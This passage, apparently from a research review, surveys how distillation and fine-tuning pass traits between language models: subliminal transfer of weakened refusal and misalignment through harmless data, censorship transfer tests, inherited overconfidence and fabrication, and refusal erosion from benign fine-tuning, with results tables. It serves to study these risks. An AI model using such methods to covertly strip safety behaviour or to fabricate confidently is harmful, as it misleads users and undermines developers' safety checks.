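Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start. The teacher takes a small step in some direction d, to θ₀ + εd. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly, on whatever prompts the experimenter has chosen. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes one gradient step to shrink the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by

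ηε·JᵀJd

and the part of this movement that lies along the teacher's direction is proportional to

dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

Because a squared length is never negative, the student either moves in the teacher's direction or, if the chosen prompts reveal nothing of the teacher's change, doesn't move along that direction at all. If the teacher's step made it fonder of owls, the student's step makes the student fonder of owls too, even though the prompts were only requests for numbers.

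The argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, because it uses the same matrix J for both the teacher's change and the student's response. Models with different starting weights have different matrices, and the same weight has a different function in each model, so the student's step need not be related to d.

The same effect occurs in a small image classifier, with no language involved. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version in which a teacher network learns to recognize handwritten digits but also has some spare outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher learns to match only those spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits without ever seeing a digit or a label.

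The theorem guarantees a direction for one step and gives little information about the size of the effect. Real distillation takes thousands of steps, during which the student's weights (and hence J) change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes the same point about the original proof. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether something as heavily trained as refusal passes from one model to another.

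### Teachers with weakened refusal

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by weakening the refusals of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, in five graded steps. At each step, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the text of the weakened model's answers to harmless prompts from a pool of 1,000, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. Because harmless training can reduce refusals by itself, they also trained a control student on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts.

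GPT-4.1 judged the answers of teachers and students to 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Step 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Step 2 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Step 3 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Step 4 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
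| Step 5 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Konig and colleagues summarize each row with a transfer ratio. It divides the student's rise in unsafe answers, relative to the control student, by the teacher's rise relative to the unaltered teacher. A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed and 1 means that everything did. At the strongest weakening the ratios are

Qwen2.5 7B: (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 54/88 ≈ 0.61

Llama 2 7B: (33 − 2)/(97 − 1) = 31/96 ≈ 0.32

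Training on harmless answers gave the Qwen student about three fifths of its teacher's loss of refusal, and the Llama student about a third of its teacher's.

With only 100 prompts per model, these ratios are rough. Sampling error alone gives 95% ranges of about 0.5 to 0.75 for Qwen and 0.2 to 0.4 for Llama, assuming the four rates in each ratio are independent. The ratios for the first step are almost meaningless because they divide by teacher changes of only 1 or 3 points. Relying on a single judge is less of a problem here than usual, because errors that are equally common for teacher and student cancel out of the ratio. However, Konig and colleagues had no human labels to check whether the errors were equally common.

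Qwen's students became steadily less safe from the second step on. Llama's students stayed at 5% or below while their teacher rose to 45%, and then the students jumped to 25%. Konig and colleagues interpret this as a sharp threshold and suggest that Llama's stronger safety training resists the signal until it becomes overwhelming.

Some delay in the transfer appears real. If Llama students had consistently inherited a quarter of their teacher's loss of safety, the third should have given about 13 unsafe answers. It gave 5, which would be unlikely at that rate. But the Llama teacher rose from 45% to 94% between the third and fourth steps, and nothing was measured in between, so the data can't show whether the student's change was sudden or gradual. Each student was also trained only once.

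It is less clear that the signal was hidden. A model that refuses less may also write fewer warnings or sound more eager to help when answering a harmless question about pancakes, and a student could learn that manner from the wording of the answers. Konig and colleagues also didn't test whether an equally strong but unrelated disturbance of the teacher would have done similar damage, which they list as future work. This matters most for Llama at the fifth step, where 19% of the teacher's outputs on the test were garbled. The distinction may not matter much to someone choosing a teacher, because harmless answers from a compromised model still made a copy of that model less safe, and checking those answers for harmful content would have found none.

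### Do good traits travel the same way?

The theorem applies to good and bad traits alike, because d can be any direction. If harmless text can transmit a teacher's loss of refusal, it should also transmit a teacher's refusals. Konig and colleagues only weakened their teachers' refusals, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in both directions.

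The bad teachers were chat models fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, which caused misbehavior well beyond that area. Students that started as copies of the original model learned from these teachers in three ways: from the teacher's text, from its probabilities on that text, and by on-policy distillation. The prompts were either 240 general requests for things like advice and summaries, or 7,500 mathematics problems. For the first two methods, another model filtered out misaligned answers before training. The table shows the percentage of coherent but misaligned answers that students of Llama 3.1 8B gave after training. The original model gave 6.7% and the bad teachers gave 83.3%.

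| What the student learned from | General requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Teacher's probabilities on the student's text | 67.2 | 24.5 |

With the original model as the baseline, the transfer ratio for the fault was about 0.66 when the teacher's text answered general requests and 0.25 when it covered mathematics. The mathematics set contained over six times as many answers, so the subject of the data clearly matters. The general requests were also somewhat related to the fault. The filter let through answers that scored just over 60 out of 100 for alignment, and a few hundred slightly bad pieces of advice can teach a model to give bad advice without any hidden channel. Mathematics is therefore the cleaner test of whether such a channel exists.

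The table also adds to the limited evidence comparing training on a teacher's text with training on its probabilities. With the same teacher and prompts, the teacher's probabilities on its own text passed on more of the fault than the text alone. Filtering didn't stop on-policy distillation from passing on the fault either. When Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, the Llama students ended at 39.6% on a broader set of tests, compared with 39.3% without the filter.

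Askin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, with the original, well-behaved model as teacher and the misaligned one as student. Good behavior returned almost completely. For Llama, training on the general requests cut the share of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4%. The rate still fell to 3.3% when the training text was the harmful answers that had made the student misaligned, with the good teacher supplying the probabilities. For Qwen3 14B, training on the same kind of harmful text cut the rate from 70.1% to 0.4%.

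At face value, these results suggest that good traits transfer better than bad ones. The filter may explain part of the difference, because it removed the worst of the bad teachers' answers and nothing comparable was done to the good teacher's. It can't explain all of it, because unfiltered on-policy students also showed the bad traits less strongly than their teachers. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made it easier to return to good behavior. This seems right to me, though perhaps incomplete, because the student only had to undo a brief, recent change and return to its earlier weights.

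The experiment therefore shows that a good teacher can restore safety that a student has lost, but not that it can instill safety in a student that never had any.

A useful skill can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of Qwen3.6 35B trained on the answers of a second copy that was better at counting letters in words. In the most successful setup, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%, while a control student in the main experiment stayed at 26.6%. A student from another model family, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, did not pick up the skill from the same kind of training, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

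### A Chinese teacher and an American student

The most publicized test with a teacher and student from different model families concerned political censorship. In July 2026 CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek's model refuses many questions about Chinese politics or answers them in the government's favor, and CTGT wanted to know whether the student would start doing the same.

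Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the test on the forum Hacker News, as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The test used 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a sensitive Chinese subject, such as the Great Leap Forward, with a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Holodomor, so that general caution about grim topics would cancel out. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores differed by 45.45 points between Chinese and other subjects. Every student stayed within one point of the model it had started from.

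Commenters immediately objected that the result was self-evident because the finance data contained no sensitive topics. Gorlla replied that this was deliberate. If the data had included questions about Tiananmen Square, the student could have copied the answers, and the experiment could not have tested for hidden transfer. He said he had expected the result because the two models don't share a starting point, but that companies considering such a teacher needed data, and that most of them use distillation for narrow tasks like this one.

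The reply is fair, but the experiment doesn't show why nothing passed to the student. One possible reason is that the teacher and student belong to different model families. Another is the narrow subject, since Askin and colleagues found that mathematics carried much less than general requests even between copies of one model. A third is the small amount of training. One critic quoted CTGT's counts of 176 on-policy examples and 181 retained answers, compared with the thousands of lists in the owl experiments. Training a copy of DeepSeek's own base model on the same finance answers would test the family explanation. If that student became censored, the null result for GPT-OSS would strongly support that explanation. CTGT plans to try a Qwen student next, but this wouldn't supply the missing comparison, because Qwen and DeepSeek are separate models even though they come from the same country.

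The news site Semafor also noted that CTGT tested a single pairing and didn't include general safety prompts. A student that doesn't inherit political refusals may still stop refusing requests for weapons, as several students did in ordinary distillation.

### Which result applies to a small student?

Konig and colleagues used the same model for teacher and student, so the two were the same size. A developer who distills a large model into a small one uses two different models, even if both come from one family. Models with different numbers of layers can't start from the same weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

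Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this matters, using small base models and animal preferences. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference than any control student, and calculated by how many percentage points those students exceeded their matched controls.

| Teacher and student, trained on number lists | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
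|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to start from the same weights, but the effect is usually slight when they don't. Among the exceptions, one student with different initial weights and data order gained 61.1 points. However, the strongest results between Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

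Blank and colleagues offer a reason for the weakness. They found that a teacher's preference works largely as a shift of its internal activity in one direction, which the student learns to imitate. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, so numbers that reflect the shift in one model have little effect on another.

Preferences can pass between different models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in their smaller comparisons copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer was barely hidden, because the teacher gave the word "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentioned bears, and the student could copy that directly. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of a version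 of the training loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. A teacher's readiness to comply could perhaps pass through its probabilities in a similar way, but they tested only preferences for animals, trees and colors. Model size also affected transfer, in a way that favors small students. The 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

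In reinforcement learning, a judge model's traits can also pass to a student through the judge's scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave judges a favorite animal and had them score lists of invented words or numbers that the students wrote. The preference reached the student in 17 of 46 usable experiments, but the effects were very small, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

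Some reports describe strong transfer between model families when the teacher answered ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers. Feng and colleagues review these reports and find that the filtered answers kept faint traces of the teacher's preference, which people and judge models could often spot. The students were learning from content in the ordinary way, which does not require shared weights. o1-mini's nuanced answers about sensitive subjects could mislead a Gemma student from a different developer in the same way.

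CTGT's result is the better guide to hidden traits when a student trains on text from a teacher in another family, and in that case the visible content of the answers deserves most of the attention. Konig and colleagues' result applies when someone fine-tunes a model on answers from an altered copy of itself. This is easy to do by accident because so many open-weight models are modified versions of a few popular ones. Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma pair falls between the two cases. The models differ in size, so they couldn't have started from the same weights, but the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Running a version of Konig and colleagues' graded test with a large teacher and a small student from the same family would show how much refusal is at risk in such pairs.

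## Calibration experiments on whether honesty is passed on

A student model can faithfully copy an honest teacher and still claim knowledge it doesn't have. Whether "I don't know" is the honest answer depends on what the answering model knows, and a small student usually knows less than its teacher. By contrast, a student can safely copy its teacher's refusal to give bomb-making instructions, because that request is dangerous whichever model receives it.

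Most experiments on honesty concern confidence, because it is easy to check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Fewer examine whether a model admits ignorance or invents facts after further training, and there is hardly any work on deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in distilled models. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes on-policy distillation from an honest supervisor model as a way to reduce deception among AI agents that work together. Each student trains on honest answers first, so measuring what distillation adds requires comparing the student after that initial training with the student after distillation. There seems to be no published test of whether sycophancy passes from teacher to student.

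### Two measures of calibration

A model's confidence can be a number it writes after its answer or the probability it assigns to the answer internally. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score instead takes each answer separately and averages the squared error:

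Brier = (1/N)·Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the confidence and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right and gives 90% confidence every time. Its ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30, and its Brier score is (6·0.1² + 4·0.9²)/10 = 0.33. If it had given 60% every time, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.24, but its confidence still wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. If it instead gives 80% to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right, the ECE is still zero, but the Brier score falls to 0.20 because right answers now tend to get more confidence than wrong ones. Many papers measure this tendency separately with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than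 chance.

### Confidence without the evidence

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the most developed argument for why distillation should produce overconfidence. They study on-policy distillation in which teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher is also given help, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. Both end their answers with a stated confidence. A teacher given the solution should be almost certain. But the training loss covers every token, including the stated confidence, so the student learns to write "0.98" after a question it would get right a third of the time.

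For the formal version, let μ(x) be the student's probability of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's probability when it also sees the evidence z. A calibrated student should state μ(x). If z carries any information about correctness beyond what the question reveals, then no function of x alone can equal μ_T(x, z), so the student can't learn to reproduce the teacher's confidence exactly. The evidence also makes the teacher's answers less varied. In terms of entropy H, which measures how spread out a distribution is,

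H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X)

where A is the answer and I is the information that the evidence gives about it. Training with reverse KL divergence then pushes the student toward the same narrow set of answers. Finally, if the evidence helps on average, then

E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

and the teacher's confidence is too high a target for the student.

Most of the argument depends on this last inequality. The student becomes overconfident because developers select evidence that helps, which they have good reason to do. If some of the evidence were misleading, the student would also see the teacher doubting and failing. The impossibility result alone wouldn't make the student overconfident, since the same proof shows that μ(x) is the best prediction, under squared error, of the teacher's chance of success.

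Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct, with chemistry questions and with tasks that require calling software tools. The table gives mean stated confidence and accuracy, in percent, before distillation and after distillation with two kinds of evidence.

| Model and task | Before | Teacher saw demonstrations | Teacher saw successful attempts or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
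| Qwen, chemistry | 89.7 / 31.0 | 97.2 / 49.1 | 93.5 / 80.6 |
| Qwen, tools | 97.1 / 64.7 | 99.6 / 67.6 | 97.3 / 66.2 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 83.1 / 33.8 | 88.2 / 45.2 | 94.9 / 63.0 |
| Olmo, tools | 91.1 / 54.4 | 98.1 / 67.6 | 98.5 / 68.0 |

Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more each time, so the gap between them shrank. Zhang, Peng and colleagues write that distillation widened the gap in almost every setting, which is inconsistent with their own figures. The models were already badly overconfident before distillation, so most of the problem must come from earlier training.

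The experiments do support a weaker claim, that distillation left the models overconfident and pushed their stated confidence so close to 100% that it could become almost useless. On the tool tasks, after learning from demonstrations, Qwen gave a right answer strictly more confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%. Olmo's figure on the same tasks rose from 35.1% to 50.3%, so distillation doesn't always cause this drop. Larger models did no better, as Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all stated confidence near 100% after the same training.

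The proposed remedy separates what the student should answer from how sure it should be. The student attempts each training question several times (eight attempts are enough), and a program calculates the share of right answers. That share replaces the stated confidence in the student's answer and in the evidence shown to the teacher. The teacher still guides the reasoning. On chemistry, ECE was 0.266 for Qwen and 0.176 for Olmo, against 0.486 and 0.429 with ordinary distillation, and accuracy changed by less than a point. The correction can make a student underconfident. Qwen's mean confidence fell to 38.2%, while its accuracy was 50.0%. The improvement also carried over only partly to a new subject. A Qwen student trained on tool tasks and tested on chemistry had an ECE of 0.358, against 0.599 with ordinary distillation.

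### A teacher that is overconfident itself

The teacher in that experiment had good reason to be confident, but teachers often don't. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used Qwen2.5 7B as a teacher on AQuA-RAT, which contains algebra problems with five answer choices each. The teacher gave its preferred answer an average probability of 74.5% but was right only 44.7% of the time. The student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text classifier with 86 million parameters. After training on the teacher's probabilities, it had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy.

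The student was therefore overconfident by about 21 points, less than its teacher's 30. Brown and Russell describe this as the teacher passing on its miscalibration. That is plausible, but they give no calibration figures for the same student trained on the correct answers without a teacher, so we can't tell how much of the overconfidence came from the teacher. The student also scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and it is very different from a chat model that writes its own answers.

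Their more informative alternative was to train a probe, a small network that takes the teacher's internal activity as input, to predict the correct option. The probe was right 50.3% of the time with 52% confidence, so the teacher's internal activity held better information than its output. A student trained on the probe's predictions had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, a gap of only 6 points. The probe was trained on correct answers, which gives it an advantage over the teacher's raw output. But a student trained on the correct answers alone reached almost the same accuracy (29.3%), so the probe's main benefit may be better calibration.

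Older work on classifiers suggests an easier fix. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes temperature scaling, which divides the teacher's logits by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. According to *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026), the scaled probabilities can remain too extreme, and the teacher's confident errors can still reach the student. Students can also inherit good calibration. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), image classifiers learned from teachers on blended pairs of images, and students of a well-calibrated teacher matched its accuracy and calibration. Students of an overconfident teacher were better calibrated than the teacher. The blending itself discourages extreme confidence, so it may explain part of the students' good calibration.

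### When the student knows less than the teacher

Even a perfectly calibrated language model can be a poor teacher of honesty. Suppose the teacher knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 factual questions, answers those, and says it doesn't know the rest. The student knows only 500 of the 800. If it copies the teacher's pattern of answering and declining, it will answer 800 questions and invent 300 of the answers, whereas an honest student would decline 500. The student may memorize the teacher's answers to questions in the training data, but that won't help it with new questions, which it will still tend to answer when it doesn't know.

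Zhang, Peng and colleagues analyzed the same mismatch, but with a worked solution in place of the facts stored in the larger model's weights. Their experiments didn't include a larger teacher, so extending their analysis to this case is an inference. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related problem they call the calibration-transfer gap, in which a confidence estimator fitted to a teacher is too optimistic for a weaker student. They say the transfer of uncertainty estimates to small agents is largely untested.

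There is little direct evidence on whether honesty is passed on. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students usually answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterward. Confidently invented answers were most common on questions that required recalling facts, which the paper attributes to teachers becoming overconfident during reinforcement learning and passing this on. Missing knowledge can't be the whole cause, because the students had usually answered these questions correctly before. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models also declined too few questions about events after their training cutoff.

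*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) covers the same problem in ordinary fine-tuning, where training a model on facts it doesn't know can teach it to fabricate. Some methods discard those examples, and others supply the missing fact in the prompt so the model learns to use a source instead of inventing an answer. Both could also work for distillation, but researchers would have to find out what the student knows before training.

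*Distilling What Matters* (2026) suppresses updates when the teacher is less certain than the student, on the grounds that an uncertain teacher is unreliable. This may protect a well-calibrated student from an unreliable teacher, but if the student is overconfident, the method could discard the examples in which the teacher is appropriately uncertain.

### What fine-tuning does to honesty

Fine-tuning can damage calibration even without a teacher model. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on facts about 200 invented authors, on chemistry questions, or on instructions in Galician. They tested it on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and on HaluEval, which measures whether it can tell an invented answer from a correct one. They also asked the model to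 state its confidence on TruthfulQA and computed a Brier score. The table gives the changes in points. One point on the Brier score is 0.01, and a rise in that score means worse calibration.

| Training data and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, all parameters | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| Invented authors, LoRA | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| Chemistry, all parameters | −5.9 | −15.3 | +1.4 |
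| Chemistry, LoRA | −0.6 | −1.6 | +5.2 |
| Galician, all parameters | −7.8 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| Galician, LoRA | −10.7 | −8.2 | +12.7 |

Training on new facts harmed calibration the most, which fits the worry about teaching a model things it doesn't know. LoRA harmed calibration too, raising the Brier score at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning did on every task.

A higher Brier score can mean that the model is wrong more often and hasn't lowered its confidence to match. If Qwen had stated 90% throughout, losing 13.9 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA would by itself have raised its score by 13.9·(0.9² − 0.1²) ≈ 11 points. But Prashant and colleagues also tried a schedule that takes smaller training steps when the loss is high. With it, the model learned the new facts equally well and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy, yet its Brier score still rose by 9.1 points. Much of that increase must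 reflect a change in how the model states its confidence.

Fine-tuned models can also stop admitting ignorance. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) introduced measures of whether a model says "I don't know" when it should. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, began making up plausible answers to questions beyond its knowledge. A probe of its internal activity could still separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Much of the lost honesty returned after only 60 updates on examples that included admissions of ignorance.

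So the model could apparently still distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its answers no longer reflected the difference. This is encouraging for fine-tuning a model that was already honest, but less so for distillation into a base model. A base model may never have expressed its uncertainty, and could need much more data to learn to do so.

### Training calibration back

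Two studies show that further training can greatly improve models' stated confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then trained each model to state its usual accuracy at that level of agreement as its confidence.

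For GPT-4.1-mini, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 on grade-school mathematics and from 0.41 to 0.08 on trivia. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if it gets at most a quarter of the questions right, so GPT-4.1-mini presumably had to answer the mathematics questions without writing out its working. The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because learning to state low confidence on every question would remove most of the error. But the AUC also rose from 0.53 to 0.76, so the model did learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

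Gains were smaller on subjects outside the training data. After training on three datasets together, ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. Models trained to rate their confidence in one answer got no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training models on that choice didn't improve their confidence ratings. Training on both tasks together lowered ECE to 0.15 on the medical and legal questions, but ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.13, still slightly worse than before training.

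Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, derived confidence targets for training from a model's internal activity. They used trivia questions with known answers to fit a probe to the activity of Qwen3 14B just before it answers. They then had the model answer other training questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained the base version of Qwen3 14B on the edited text. Average ECE on three sets of factual questions from outside the training data fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on the unedited text gave 0.522, so nearly all the improvement came from the new confidence labels. With Ministral 3 8B, the method lowered ECE from 0.634 to 0.140.

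The obvious alternative label is the share of a model's attempts that are right, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues use in their remedy. Xi and colleagues found that this share estimated the model's accuracy better than the probe did, but training on it produced a worse student, with an ECE of 0.227 for Qwen. Their explanation is that the share varies in ways the model's internal activity doesn't reflect, and the student can only memorize that variation question by question. The probe's scores come from that activity, so the student can learn to produce similar scores for new questions. A larger teacher's confidence seems even less suitable as a label, because it depends on facts the student may not know.

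The probe fails on errors that a model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the retrained model's stated confidence also stayed high. If a student has thoroughly learned one of its teacher's errors, this kind of training probably won't lower its confidence in that error.

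## Controlled experiments on fine-tuning with harmless data

Harmless data damaged Qwen's calibration, and such data can also weaken refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear demonstration of the effect on refusal.

They fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly and on Alpaca, a similar public collection of instructions. They trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) and used the officially recommended settings for Llama. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

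After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The increases were slightly smaller after training on Dolly, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Llama's share also rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. These increases are too large to be explained by chance on 330 prompts.

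Qi and colleagues also trained both models on a small set of explicitly harmful examples, which raised the rates to 91.8% and 80.0%. This removed most of the refusals, which harmless data had mostly left in place. After training on harmless data, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, in both models and with every dataset.

### What newer models show

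Experiments on newer models confirm that harmless data can weaken refusal, but the size of the effect varies widely. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds. In every case, both models complied with many more SORRY-Bench requests after training. The compliance rate varied by seed, ranging from 73% to 82% for Llama after four epochs on Dolly. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, which would have refused less before training.

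Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs, then tested them on HEx-PHI, a benchmark from Qi and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%.

| Model and method | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, 100 examples | Unsafe, 5,000 examples | MMLU, before | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
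|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all parameters | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all parameters | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

With batches of 20, five epochs on 100 examples amount to only 25 weight updates, so the collapse in the first row is surprisingly fast. But the same 25 updates lowered Llama's MMLU score by nearly 14 points, and training on 5,000 examples left it scoring close to chance, so nobody would deploy that model. Guo and colleagues stress that usefulness suffers much less than safety. This is a reasonable reading of Qwen's result at 100 examples, where MMLU fell by less than 5 points, but a generous reading of Llama's. The full-parameter settings seem too aggressive to represent typical practice for either model.

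Starting from a safer model didn't help. Guo and colleagues further trained a copy of Llama on 256 refusals, which lowered its unsafe rate to 0%. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7%, higher than for the ordinary version after the same fine-tuning.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that experimenters should choose their settings as a developer would, by how well the model learns its new task. They used LoRA to train four models on four tasks with checkable answers, and for each task kept the version with the highest accuracy. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,840 harmful prompts, as judged by Llama Guard.

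| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The rate changed by less than 3 points in ten of the sixteen cases. It fell sharply in three others, all with Qwen3 4B, which started out unusually unsafe.

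The two largest rises come mostly from Llama Guard labeling harmless single-letter replies unsafe. After learning to answer science questions with a single letter, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests the same way. A bare "B" in reply to a request for bomb-making instructions doesn't help anyone, but it isn't a refusal either. Models trained on one-word answers could therefore have low figures and still have lost some safety behavior, which would appear if someone got them to write full sentences.

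The table may also make fine-tuning look slightly safer than it is. Unsafe answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common, while accuracy kept rising, so choosing the most accurate version usually meant choosing a late one. A developer who stopped after one epoch could end up with a less safe model.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless examples that affect a model much as harmful ones do. They compared examples by the model's internal activity and by gradients, the directions in which the examples push the weights. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary, the most damaging examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

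The ranking has not held up well on newer models. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the gradient version to sort Dolly examples into five groups and trained a separate model on each. With Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers fell steadily from 56.6% for the group ranked most dangerous to 16.9% for the group ranked safest. With Qwen3 8B, the group ranked most dangerous produced only 3.5% unsafe answers, while the middle group produced 38.7%. Under the harsh settings Guo and colleagues used, even the 100 Alpaca examples ranked safest took Llama 3.1 8B to 52.7% unsafe answers, compared with 76.2% for 100 random ones, so careful selection reduced the damage but fell far short of preventing it.

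#### Scoring every example

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a risk score of their own. They first make two reference copies of the model, one trained on harmful answers and one trained to prefer safe answers. For each weight matrix m, let d_m be the direction from the original weights to the harmful copy and s_m the direction to the safe one, both scaled to length 1. Let ΔW_m be the change that one training step on example z would make to that matrix. The score is

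risk(z) = Σ_m ⟨ΔW_m/‖ΔW_m‖, d_m − s_m⟩

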